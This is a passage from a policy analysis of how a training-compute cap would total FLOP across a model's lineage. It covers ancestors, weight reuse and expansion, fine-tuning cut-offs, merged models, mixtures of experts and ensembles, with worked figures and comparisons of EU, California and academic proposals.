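The size of a run includes all computations in its causal history back to before September 2021. This covers base models, models that "may have been used to generate some of the training data", and the models that went into those. In an example from a reply to the post, run Z fine-tunes model Y, which is itself a fine-tune of model X, and the runs that produced X and Y both count towards the limit for Z. Each ancestor's compute counts in full, including that of teacher models, so the earlier model trained on A's text totals 1.21e26 FLOP, whoever trained A. The post doesn't mention shared ancestors. The natural reading gives the merged model a total of 15, because a history contains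 each computation only once, but a literal reading of "recursively aggregate" could give 25.

Dalrymple also adjusts for numerical precision. A multiplication of 16-bit numbers counts as 1.2 "standard FLOPs", one of 8-bit numbers as 1.0, and one in a common 4-bit format as 0.7. Erben and colleagues would count all formats equally because they think precision makes only a marginal difference to models with the same FLOP count. Dalrymple calls the coefficients negotiable and would prefer to base them on comparisons of models trained at different precisions with the same FLOP count.

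A safe harbour exempts developers from the tracing if everything fed into the run is either random numbers or sequences of bytes that provably existed before September 2021, strung together in random order. The order presumably has to be random because a developer could otherwise spell out a new text using old letters. The wording doesn't seem to cover selection, however. A developer could have a 2026 model pick out the best twentieth of the old web, and that model would go uncounted because every byte would still be old. A file of weights from 2020 is also an old sequence of bytes, so models from before the date appear to go uncounted too. That matters little, because Nardo puts the footprint of frontier models in 2022 at about 1e24 FLOP, one percent of a 1e26 cap.

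Dalrymple gives no reason for the date. It falls more than a year before chatbots came into wide use, so text written before that date includes little machine-generated text.

Data created since then is much harder to handle. Developers can still use new text, and it adds nothing to the total if no model helped produce it, but they lose the safe harbour and have to investigate. A 2026 web crawl contains unknown amounts of text from many chatbots, and a chatbot can easily meet the "may have been used" test for being counted. If ten unrelated chatbots took 5e25 FLOP each, the developer starts with a total of 5e26, five times a 1e26 cap, before doing any training. The alternative is a model with no information about the past five years. Moving the cut-off to September 2024 wouldn't solve the problem, because it would exempt GPT-4 and everything it had written by then, and Nardo estimates that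 GPT-4 alone took 2.8e25 FLOP.

The burden of proof falls on the developer, because the safe harbour covers only material that "can be proven" to be old. A dated public archive would probably be enough, as would a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) published before the date. A newspaper's private archive from 2015 might fail the test because nobody published a hash of it in time. The post leaves verification to future work.

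### Other places to stop

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre defines a model's "compute causal graph" as every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output, including the training of any teacher model. The graph extends back through earlier models and stops where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". The accompanying cap is 1e27 FLOP, which an international agency could raise or lower.

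This deals with new human writing far better than a fixed date does, but much depends on what "significant" means. Presumably a journalist who rewrites a chatbot's draft breaks the chain and a contractor who changes one sentence per page doesn't, but a developer who wants to hide a large teacher could afford to pay for edits that fall somewhere in between.

Aguirre also leaves out trial runs that people discard on their own judgment. If a developer trains ten models with 1e25 FLOP each and a researcher keeps the best, the total is 1e25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues reach the same result because they regard failed branches as a contribution to the field in general, while Casper and colleagues would count all 1e26. If a program picks the best model instead, the discarded runs influence the outcome without human judgment, so they seem to count under Aguirre's definition. AI systems now do a growing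 share of research at the leading laboratories, so this distinction could affect many cases.

A stopping rule can also be based on size. Erben and colleagues, for example, let developers leave 20% of the compute untracked. They compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates leaves an error of about 18%, which they rounded up to 20%. The figure therefore reflects measurement error in estimates made for a reporting threshold, and doesn't show that a fifth of the compute is unimportant to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues themselves cite a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of its original compute.

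Under a lineage cap, the rule would understate compute most if developers applied it separately at each stage. Suppose a model has a declared total of 8e25 FLOP and its developer trains it further with 1.9e25. That is about 19% of the new total, so the developer leaves it out and the declared total stays at 8e25. After five such rounds, the true total is 1.75e26. Erben and colleagues apply their 20% limit to all the small items combined, and a cap would have to extend this to the whole lineage, carrying the omitted compute forward from model to model. A lower limit would also help. If omissions across a lineage could not exceed 2% of its total, the true total could be only about 2% above the declared one.

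Casper and colleagues stop the count at ownership by exempting what other developers have released openly. In an ancestry graph, an open release cuts every arrow that leaves it. They also count partners as one developer, but note that this works only if there is a formal agreement. Two companies with a tacit understanding could take turns adding 9e25 FLOP and publishing the result. After three turns, the model has had 2.7e26 FLOP of training, but neither company has had to count more than 9e25. A single company can do the same if it publishes its weights and waits out the six months or so in which its own releases may still count.

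### When a family reaches the cap

Loopholes aside, a family that keeps its weights and keeps training will use up any fixed cap, because its total compute can only rise. Suppose the cap is 1e26 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 6e25, then updates it every quarter with another 1e25. The family reaches the cap after one year, and from then on even a safety repair would need the kind of fixed allowance discussed earlier. Updates could continue indefinitely only if they kept shrinking. For example, if the first used 2e25 and each later one used half as much as the one before, those updates would never total more than 4e25.

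The developer can reset the total to zero by starting again from random weights. This discards the old training, but matching the old model takes less compute as time passes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training to a given performance. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer can match a 9e25 FLOP model two years later with 1e25 FLOP, leaving nine tenths of a 1e26 cap for further training. However, if the old model writes training text for its successor, Dalrymple's rule adds the old total to the successor's.

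Fresh starts also use compute that lineage totals leave out. *MeMo* (2026) includes a small experiment on updating a model when a second batch of data arrives. Retraining on both batches used about 72 GPU-hours over the two rounds, while training on the new batch alone and merging the results used 48. The retrained model was more accurate, by 11.0% or 19.1% depending on the model it worked with. Yet both have the same lineage total, 48 GPU-hours plus the training of the model they started from, because the retrained model doesn't descend from the abandoned first attempt. With ten equal batches, retraining every time would use 55 batches' worth of compute, compared with 10 for merging. A lineage cap may therefore push developers towards using more compute overall, which is a problem if the cap is meant to slow them down.

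Raising the cap on a schedule lets old families continue. Nardo would keep every model's footprint below 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP. This ceiling grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58%, a year, compared with a trend that Nardo put at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The ceiling is 6.3e24 FLOP in 2026 and reaches 1e26 FLOP in 2032. A family exactly at the ceiling in 2032 could add 5.8e25 FLOP by the following year, while a new family could use the whole 1.58e26 FLOP.

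Nardo offers the formula as a shared target, like the 2°C climate goal, rather than a law, and anchors it to 2022 so that nobody gains by dragging out negotiations. GPT-4 already exceeded the limit when the post appeared, and would not have been allowed until 2029. Commenters objected that governments are less likely to adopt a limit that existing models already break. They also worried about overhang, meaning that if the limit rises more slowly than the supply of hardware, anyone who breaks it can get far ahead.

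Dalrymple's limits would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump at the end of a pause, and an expert board could quickly lower them after a discovery that allows more capable models to be trained with the same compute. Such a cut could immediately put existing model families over the cap. The law should then forbid further training of those families, but not treat training that was legal at the time as a breach. Pachocki's proposed limits, which are based on pretraining loss, would not follow a calendar. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

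Advice on raising reporting thresholds doesn't carry over to caps. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP because the lower figure covers more models than regulators can examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 1e26, though Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest that the second range may be too high. Having too many models to examine is a good reason to raise a reporting threshold, but not a cap, which is meant to prevent those models from being trained. Erben and colleagues also consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. A cap set that way would never rise again, since nobody could lawfully train a larger model.

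The remaining option is to discount old compute over time. If a family's counted total halves each year, a developer can add 5e25 FLOP every year indefinitely without exceeding a 1e26 cap. After ten years, the model would have received 5e26 FLOP of training. The cap would then limit the rate of training, which suits a legislature that wants to slow progress better than one that wants to bound capability. The discount should depend on elapsed time. If the total were instead halved at each training stage, five trivial rounds of fine-tuning would reduce an inherited 8e25 FLOP to 2.5e24.

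The best argument for fading is that the same amount of compute used to produce less capability. Researchers express this as effective compute, which measures better methods by how much more compute a training run would need to perform as well without them. But the same reasoning supports the opposite adjustment. Nardo leaves old compute at its original value and multiplies new compute by the gain from any major algorithmic innovation. Suppose a model took 6e25 FLOP in 2024, its developer adds 3e25 in 2026, and efficiency has improved threefold a year, or ninefold in all. Both methods treat one new operation as worth nine old ones. Fading divides the old compute by nine, for a total of about 3.7e25, well below a 1e26 cap. Nardo's adjustment multiplies the new compute by nine, for a total of 3.3e26, more than three times the cap. Fading lets capability under the cap grow as methods improve,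 while Nardo's adjustment holds it back. If a regulator applied the threefold gain every year, the raw compute allowed for a fresh model would fall by almost half annually, even with the ceiling rising 58% a year.

Both adjustments also need an efficiency figure, which could change abruptly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research inside an AI company. At that rate, fading would remove nearly all of the previous year's training from the total, and Nardo's adjustment would count each new operation as a million.

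## Models that start from earlier weights

When a new model starts from an old model's weights, most rulebooks add all of the old model's training compute to the new model's total. In the ancestry graph, the arrow between the two models then has a weight of 1. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly support counting all of it. Rules are harder to draft for updates so small that a rule might ignore them, and for models that reuse only part of an ancestor.

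### What the new model inherits

In continued pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, the new model inherits every parameter of the old one. The starting point can be a copy saved during training instead of the released model. Training runs often end with a phase in which the updates to the weights shrink, and *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) tested both finished models and copies saved before that phase as starting points. If a developer releases a model at 6e25 FLOP but builds its successor from a copy saved at 5e25 FLOP, the successor inherits 5e25 FLOP.

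Developers can also fine-tune a model while keeping its original weights frozen. They train small added modules, often low-rank adapters (LoRA), then merge them into the original weights. In *Growing Transformers* (2025), a model returns to its earlier size of 269.7 million parameters after merging, so an inspector can't detect the extra training from the model's size.

The compute used to train adapters is also easy to underestimate. If there are adapters throughout the model, freezing the original weights saves only 2 of the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, those that calculate how the original weights should change. Training a billion adapter parameters inside a 500-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 4 × 5e11, or 2e12 FLOP per token. Applying the usual formula to the adapters alone gives 6e9, which is more than 300 times too low. Erben and colleagues list partly frozen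 updates among the operations that count.

In pruning, a developer deletes the layers, neurons or individual weights that seem to contribute least, then usually trains the remaining model to recover some of the lost performance. All of the smaller model's initial weights come from its parent.

Expansion makes the parent part of a larger model. A developer can widen a network by duplicating each neuron and halving the weights leading out of it. Before any new training, the larger network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that, with suitably adjusted training settings, the larger network would also learn exactly as the small one would, so they add a little noise to let the copies diverge.

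To deepen a network, a developer can repeat the whole stack of layers (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that repeating in place works better for models that have already been trained for a long time. They also enlarged mixture-of-experts models by copying each expert with slight noise, which worked much better than adding experts with random weights.

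For an expanded model, an auditor should calculate the compute for each stage of training from the model's size during that stage, as *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) does. Suppose a developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, expands it to 200 billion parameters and trains it on 5 trillion more tokens. The stages take 3e24 and 6e24 FLOP, for a total of 9e24. Applying the final size to all 15 trillion tokens would give 1.8e25, twice the actual compute. *KITE* (2026), a paper on expanding language models, adds all of the source model's training compute to that of the later stage when it compares the result with other models on an equal budget of about 5.2e21 FLOP.

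### What inherited compute is worth

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) collected papers from 2022 to 2024 in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. They proposed lowering the US reporting threshold, then 1e26 FLOP, to 5e25 or even 2e25 for expanded models. They also cite a 2023 measure by Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which divides the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch ("adjusted" compute) by the compute actually used. Reusing weights saves compute when this ratio is above 1.

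The savings were measured on small models, and some of the figures leave out the compute used to train the ancestor. Ma and colleagues name several well-known expansion methods whose inventors did not count the small model's training because it had already been done. The collection includes figures from two of those methods, Mango and LiGO. The 76% is Mango's saving on an image model. A lineage total includes the ancestor's compute, so a cap that counted ancestors and also applied the full 76% discount would partly count the same compute twice.

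Ma and colleagues report their results with and without the compute used to train the initial small model. They doubled the width of a GPT-2 language model and trained it further until it matched a model of the same size trained from scratch. Training the small model took 1.06e19 FLOP, the further training took 6.5e18, and training the model from scratch took 3.8e19. Barnett's ratio is 5.8 if the small model's compute is excluded and 2.2 if it is counted in full. For an image classifier, the two ratios are 2.0 and 1.3, but the expanded model matched the one trained from scratch only on the training data and did worse on new images. The GPT-2 figures also leave out a search for good training settings, which took another 2e19 FLOP. Including the search would cancel nearly all the saving that remains after counting the small model, although the search should take a smaller share of the compute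 for larger models.

At a larger scale, Wang and colleagues expanded a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of a trillion tokens. The expanded model was 10.6% more accurate than a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. In a separate comparison that included the ancestor's compute in the budget, expansion did about as well as training from scratch, or slightly better, so an operation used to train the ancestor contributed roughly as much as a new one.

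A developer can also plan the expansion as part of a single run. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, deepened models partway through training and reduced the compute needed, compared with a standard model, by a factor of 1.55 at 1e20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2e21. They project a factor of 2.7 at 1e25, but this extrapolates across almost four orders of magnitude. Part of the gain comes from a separate change to how information passes between blocks of layers, which alone gave a factor of 1.25 at 1e20.

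For language models, these studies put the ratio between about 1 and 2 when the ancestor counts in full, so a weight of 1 does not look too strict, at least for bases that suit the purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest treating expansion more strictly than that, but it would be odd to single out this technique. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a newer optimizer, Muon, improved compute efficiency by 40%, and the rules discussed so far do not lower the cap for models trained with it. Expansion is also an improvement in methods, and is better handled by whatever adjustment the cap makes for algorithmic progress in general.

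### When further training outweighs the start

A developer might argue that an ancestor should drop out of the total after enough further training. Liew and Kato provide the best evidence on this, from more than 450 runs with models of up to about a billion parameters. They trained each base on D₁ tokens, trained it again on D₂ tokens, sometimes after expansion, and fitted the final loss with

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

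where E is the loss that no amount of training removes and the other constants are positive. A longer first stage gives the second a better start but makes it improve more slowly. Collecting the D₁ terms shows that the first stage stops mattering when log D₂ reaches α₁/α₃. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that a longer-trained base leads to a worse final model.

Part of this pattern appears in Liew and Kato's data. When they doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the expanded version led at first, but a model trained from scratch on the same number of second-stage tokens eventually overtook it, even though the comparison did not count the expanded model's first-stage training. But they could not confirm that heavily trained bases end up behind lightly trained ones. They trained a very small expanded model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and random variation between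 runs hid any difference.

Wang and colleagues found that more compute in the ancestor led to a better expanded model. This need not contradict the slower improvement, because they gave every model the same limited amount of further training, and in that range the better start can still outweigh it.

An expiry rule would be hard to apply because the point at which the starting weights stop mattering depends on constants that vary with the model, the data and the method. It would also make little difference when the later training is much larger than the ancestor's. If the ancestor took 5e24 FLOP and the lineage total is 9.5e25 FLOP, dropping the ancestor lowers the total by about 5%.

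A heavily trained base model is the difficult case. Suppose a model has used 8e25 FLOP of a 1e26 FLOP cap and its weights now respond poorly to new data. Those weights may be worth less than 8e25 FLOP of training but more than nothing. Counting the full amount is then too strict, and the developer may have to throw away useful work. However, the developer can start again from random weights with the whole cap available. A developer who keeps the old weights presumably expects to gain from them, so it seems reasonable to count the compute used to train them.

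### Cut-offs for small updates

Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining disguised as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, and it is common. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

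The 15% is roughly the increase in compute needed to lower a model's loss by 2%. The calculation uses an estimated standard deviation of about 1% for the loss in the data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates loss to model size and training data. Loss must therefore fall by about 2% for 95% confidence that a model has really improved. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. This 14.4% increase is rounded up to 15%.

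This calculation leaves out the part of the loss that training cannot remove. If that part were half the loss, a 2% fall in the total would be a 4% fall in the other half and would take 31% more compute. A larger problem for a cap is that the figure marks the smallest reliably detectable improvement in average loss, which is a poor guide to particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. In Kaplan's figures for the Claude Sonnet models, capability likewise rose while pretraining loss hardly changed.

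The EU's one-third rule determines who counts as a model's provider, rather than capping training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, all later training by the original provider belongs to the same model. An outside company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to be significant but cites no experiment. It chose a relative figure because larger models need more compute to learn the same amount of new data.

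The rule therefore decides who has the duties, and copying it into a cap to decide which compute counts would be a mistake. Even for thresholds, the rule leaves a gap. If an outsider adds 2.5e24 FLOP to a model trained with 9e24, the total passes the 1e25 threshold for systemic risk, but the outsider has added only 28% of the original compute and would not normally become the provider.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute for deciding when a fine-tuned model counted as new. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3e25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model, while a smaller amount created only a "derivative". Fine-tuning a model that began below 1e26 would not have counted.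 Under a cap of 1e26, the rule would mostly apply to models already over the limit, and 3e25 operations would be a very generous allowance for training them further.

The table shows what happens if a cap of 1e26 FLOP ignores updates below each cut-off. The starting model has 6e25 FLOP of training and receives five updates at or just under the cut-off. The last column tests a single round of reinforcement learning that takes 1.5e25 FLOP, a quarter of the original compute.

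| Cut-off | Largest ignored update | True total after five updates | Reinforcement learning of 1.5e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the first model, all updates added together | 9e24 in all | 6.9e25 | counts |
| 15% of the latest model, each update separately | 9e24 at first, then rising | 1.2e26 | counts |
| One third of the latest model, each update separately | 2e25 at first, then rising | 2.5e26 | ignored |
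| 3e25, each update separately | 3e25 | 2.1e26 | ignored |

Only the first version still limits total compute when a model is updated repeatedly, and even that version lets a model with 9.5e25 FLOP reach about 1.09e26. Once the updates together pass 15%, all of them start to count toward the cap, so a few more hours of training could take that model from under the cap to 9% over it.

The 25% in the last column comes from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of its compute went to post-training and 80% to pretraining, so post-training used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took only about 1% of its pretraining compute. A cut-off that seemed harmless for the older practice can now leave out the stage that teaches a model to reason. The measured share also depends on whether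 the rule counts the compute used to generate the model's attempts. If generating them takes four fifths of post-training compute, a rule that counts only weight updates would record 5% instead of 25%, which is below every cut-off in the table.

Expanding a model after training creates a similar problem. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) notes that developers use far less data when they expand a finished model than when they expand one during pretraining. They could therefore produce a much larger model whose new training falls under a percentage cut-off.

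A cap should therefore count later training from the first operation. Large developers know how much compute they use, so a cut-off saves them little work. Small outside users do need an exemption, which could cover later training up to a low fixed amount, such as 1e23 FLOP per lineage. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2e20 FLOP, so more than 200 such projects would fit within that amount. Each user would pass on a running total with the weights, and the whole total would count once it exceeded 1e23 FLOP. Some effective improvements that take little compute would still escape the cap, but they would under full counting too, since adding 0.1% to a total rarely takes it over a cap.

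### Partial copies, missing records and pruned models

If a developer copies 10 of an ancestor's 80 layers and starts the rest at random, the training of the copied layers still depended on the other 70, because the error signal passed through the whole network. Counting only an eighth of the ancestor's compute would ignore this. The fraction is also ambiguous. A model expanded from 17 to 70 billion parameters contains all of its ancestor, but the ancestor's parameters make up only about a quarter of the new model. Any proportional rule would have to choose between these fractions, and a developer could then design a model to reduce whichever fraction the rule used.

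The simpler rule is to count all of an ancestor's training compute whenever a developer copies any of its trained weights. Even copying only the table that turns tokens into numbers would count, though a developer could avoid this by training a new table. Replacing a copied part should take little compute if that part adds little to the model. There is not yet good evidence on how much a few layers contribute to an ancestor's value, and better measurements might justify counting less of the ancestor's compute for some kinds of partial copy.

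The European Commission offers a fallback for outside modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute. They compare their own compute with a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and with a third of 1e23 FLOP otherwise. This in effect assumes that the original used the minimum compute for its class. The assumption is cautious for deciding whether a modification is large, because a smaller original makes the modification look larger. It would be lax under a cap, because a systemic-risk model of unknown size could have used 2e26 FLOP.

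A cap instead needs a high estimate of the ancestor's training compute. Anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters, so the main unknown is the amount of training data. The Commission's examples include models with as few as 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. If an inspector assumes that much data for a 70-billion-parameter model, the estimate is 6 × 7e10 × 3.6e13, or 1.5e25 FLOP, plus a margin for post-training and for any of the model's ancestors. The developer could replace this with a lower figure by producing records. If a high estimate is impossible, the law should treat the ancestor as having used the entire cap, leaving only the small fixed amount for further training. Publishers of open weights would then have a reason to disclose their compute, because otherwise their models would be nearly useless as starting points.

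Information about a model's ancestors will often be missing. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a paper on building a large model from smaller ones, says that reports on frontier models acknowledge this practice only "obliquely". An outsider may therefore not know that an ancestor exists.

A pruned model should also carry its parent's full total. If a rule counted only the share of parameters that survived, a developer could take a model with 8e25 FLOP of training, delete half of it, claim a total of 4e25, and then restore its original size by duplicating layers. The model would need some retraining, but a 1e26 cap would leave up to 6e25 FLOP for that, and the developer could repeat the process later.

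Full counting overstates what a heavily pruned model can do. This is a serious drawback for a reporting threshold, because a small model made for phones could subject its developer to duties meant for frontier systems. It matters less under a cap, because if the parent is within the limit, the pruned model is too, and it can receive as much further training as the parent could. But if the parent was already over the cap when the law took effect, its pruned versions could receive only the small fixed amount of new training. 1e23 FLOP would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter pruned model on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

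## Merged models and models assembled from parts

A developer can also build one model out of several trained ones, either by averaging their weights or by keeping them side by side in a larger network, as in a mixture of experts. The cap can apply to the combined compute behind all of them, with any shared ancestor counted once, or only to the compute behind the model with the largest total. Erben and colleagues use the combined compute for averaged models and the largest total for mixtures of experts. Recent experiments support nearly the opposite rule, because separately trained experts gain much more when they are assembled into a mixture than when they are averaged.

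### Averaging weights

The simplest merge combines checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during one training run. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and averaging several recent ones cancels some of the noise. The base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) came from averaging checkpoints over a window of 500 billion tokens in a run of 25 trillion. Averaging has a similar effect to shrinking the updates towards the end of training, and *WSM* (2025) derives this link mathematically. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods by training two copies of a model on 250 billion more tokens, one with full-sized updates and the other with shrinking ones. A model made by averaging the first copy's checkpoints performed better than both copies at first and later matched the second.

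The compute used for a merge of checkpoints from a single run is easy to count. If a developer averages checkpoints saved at 8e25, 9e25 and 1e26 FLOP, adding their totals would give 2.7e26, but the run used only 1e26. Erben and colleagues count only the compute added between one checkpoint and the next, which gives the right answer, and so does counting only the largest checkpoint total.

The two rules diverge when a developer fine-tunes several copies of a base model and merges these siblings:

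merged = base + λ × [(sibling 1 − base) + … + (sibling k − base)]

Setting λ to 1/k gives the plain average. Erben and colleagues concede that counting all the compute behind merged models overstates the gain in capability.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that siblings merge well because fine-tuning mostly preserves the base model's internal arrangement, so a given unit plays the same role in each of them. Models trained from different random weights lack this correspondence. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured the resulting damage as a "loss barrier", the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights minus the average loss of the two models. For two Pythia language models with a billion parameters each, the barrier was 4.60, enough to ruin the blend.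 Rearranging both networks in ways that leave their outputs unchanged cut it to 0.23. With the same method, the barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it was much higher for the similarly sized OLMo-7B. Even a barrier of zero would guarantee only that the blend's loss is no higher than its parents' average. If two unrelated models took 5e25 FLOP each, summing their training compute assigns 1e26 FLOP to a blend that may well be worse than either.

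Merging siblings does bring gains, but they level off quickly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merges of up to nine specialists, using base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average loss followed

L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where N is the size of the base model, k is the number of specialists, b is a small constant, and L∞ is the loss that the merge approaches as k grows. Five specialists delivered about 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six delivered 90%. The reason is that averaging cancels the differences between the specialists' changes without making their common part any larger. However many specialists a developer adds, the merge only approaches the base plus their average change. A bigger base helps more: with nine specialists, the loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at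 32 billion.

The earlier *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) compared 384 merges with the specialists they combined. Each merge combined two to eight specialists, built from Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion parameters. On the specialists' own tasks, a merge of two 8-billion-parameter models kept 66% of their performance, while a merge of eight kept 39%. When the base model had first been trained to follow instructions (instruction-tuned), the figures were 91% and 86%. Merges did best on tasks that none of the specialists had been trained on, where merges of more than six instruction-tuned models with at least 24 billion parameters beat a single model trained on all eight types of task.

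Joint training is the fairer comparison for a compute rule because it shows what the same data could have achieved in one run. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) includes such a test on a small decision-making model. On a scale where 100% means matching the specialists, the best practical merge of five models reached 64%, and joint training on all their data scored 56 points higher (uncertainty range 40 to 97 points). The range is wide and the result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that training compute split across siblings can produce much less capability after averaging than the same compute used in one run.

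### Mixtures built from trained models

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which ones process each token. Some mixtures are trained as a single network from the start, so the compute for that run covers the whole model. One example is Mixtral, which *MixtureKit* (2025) describes as having eight experts, two of them active per token. Developers can also train the experts separately, even at different companies, and combine them afterwards.

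*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each expert started from that model and trained on 50 billion tokens from a separate collection, such as mathematics or code. Each trained alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that it learned to work in combination with experts it had not trained with.

The table shows average scores on 24 tasks for the version with four experts.

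| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 |
| Experts assembled into a mixture | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

The averaged model did no better than the best specialist. The mixture did slightly better than a joint run with the same compute, but the joint run saw only half the data, because training the whole mixture at once takes about twice as much compute per token. A cap limits compute rather than data, however, and separate training did no worse for the same compute.

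A second test started from a stronger model, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. A three-expert mixture and an ordinary model received the same further training budget. The mixture scored 52.8 and the ordinary model 49.8, but the mixture took 2.5 times as much compute to run.

The method depends on planning for assembly before the experts are trained. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen partner, the assembled model scored 38.8, below the mathematics specialist alone. A developer who combines unrelated finished models into a mixture should therefore expect much weaker results, at least without further joint training.

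Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training. They took a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts went through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts had only fine-tuning. To assemble the mixture, they kept the experts separate, averaged their shared layers, and trained a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

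Across seven areas, the original model averaged 31.3, the best single specialist 39.3, and the mixture 49.1. Retraining one model on all the new material gave 47.8 without the further pretraining and 50.5 with it. Averaging separately trained models gave 36.9 without further pretraining and only 6.5 with it, presumably because the longer training had moved their weights too far apart.

Most of the mixture's advantage is breadth. It scored 56.2 in mathematics, against 55.8 for the mathematics specialist, and 49.9 in code, against 50.4 for the code specialist. General reasoning improved by only one point over the original model, and knowledge did not improve. Shi and colleagues found somewhat more than breadth. Their full version, with eight experts, scored 60.4 on a broad academic exam, while no single member scored above 56.5. But neither project shows that pooling many experts produces the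 deeper ability that a much longer single training run might.

### Image parts and ensembles

Many models that handle both images and text combine parts trained separately. Erben and colleagues add up the compute for all the parts. If the text part took 9e25 FLOP and the image part 5e24, the total is 9.5e25 plus the compute for any training that connects them. When a single network is trained on both kinds of data from the start, there is only one run to count.

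An ensemble keeps its members as separate models. It may send each question to the most suitable member, or run several members and average their predicted probabilities for the next token. Erben and colleagues add no training compute for ensembling, because it changes no parameters, and argue that it doesn't typically produce abilities its members lack. In the full FlexOlmo comparison, however, an ensemble that averaged probabilities scored 47.6, compared with 42.4 for its best member. Like the mixtures, it seems to have gained mainly by drawing on different members for different subjects.

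### Ten models, three kinds of total

Under the study's rule, the earlier mixture of ten models trained with 1e25 FLOP each counts as 1e25 FLOP rather than 1e26. The count for the same ten models under the study's other rules depends heavily on how they are combined. For the shared-base column, suppose the models share a base trained with 8e24 FLOP and each adds 2e24 FLOP of its own.

| How the ten models are combined | Study's total, unrelated models | Study's total, shared base | EU annex, unrelated models |
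|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 1e26 | 2.8e25 | 1e26 |
| Parts for different media | 1e26 | not specified | 1e26 |
| Experts in a mixture | 1e25 | 1e25 | 1e26 |
| Ensemble | 1e25 each | 1e25 each | not addressed |

Adding an image part's compute in full while ignoring that of a smaller code expert is hard to justify, because each brings an ability that the rest of the model lacked. Erben and colleagues compare the mixture to an ensemble because both reuse existing abilities, but a model made by attaching an image part to a text part does this too. They also acknowledge that the experts' training meets their basic test for inclusion, since it directly shaped parameters in the final model. The largest-constituent rule is therefore a practical exception to their own principle, and the sample guidance at the end of their study omits it.

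Some models fit two of the categories. Morrison and colleagues, for example, built a mixture with averaged attention layers and separate experts. An auditor could treat it as a merge and add up the compute of all the branches, or as a mixture and count only the largest branch.

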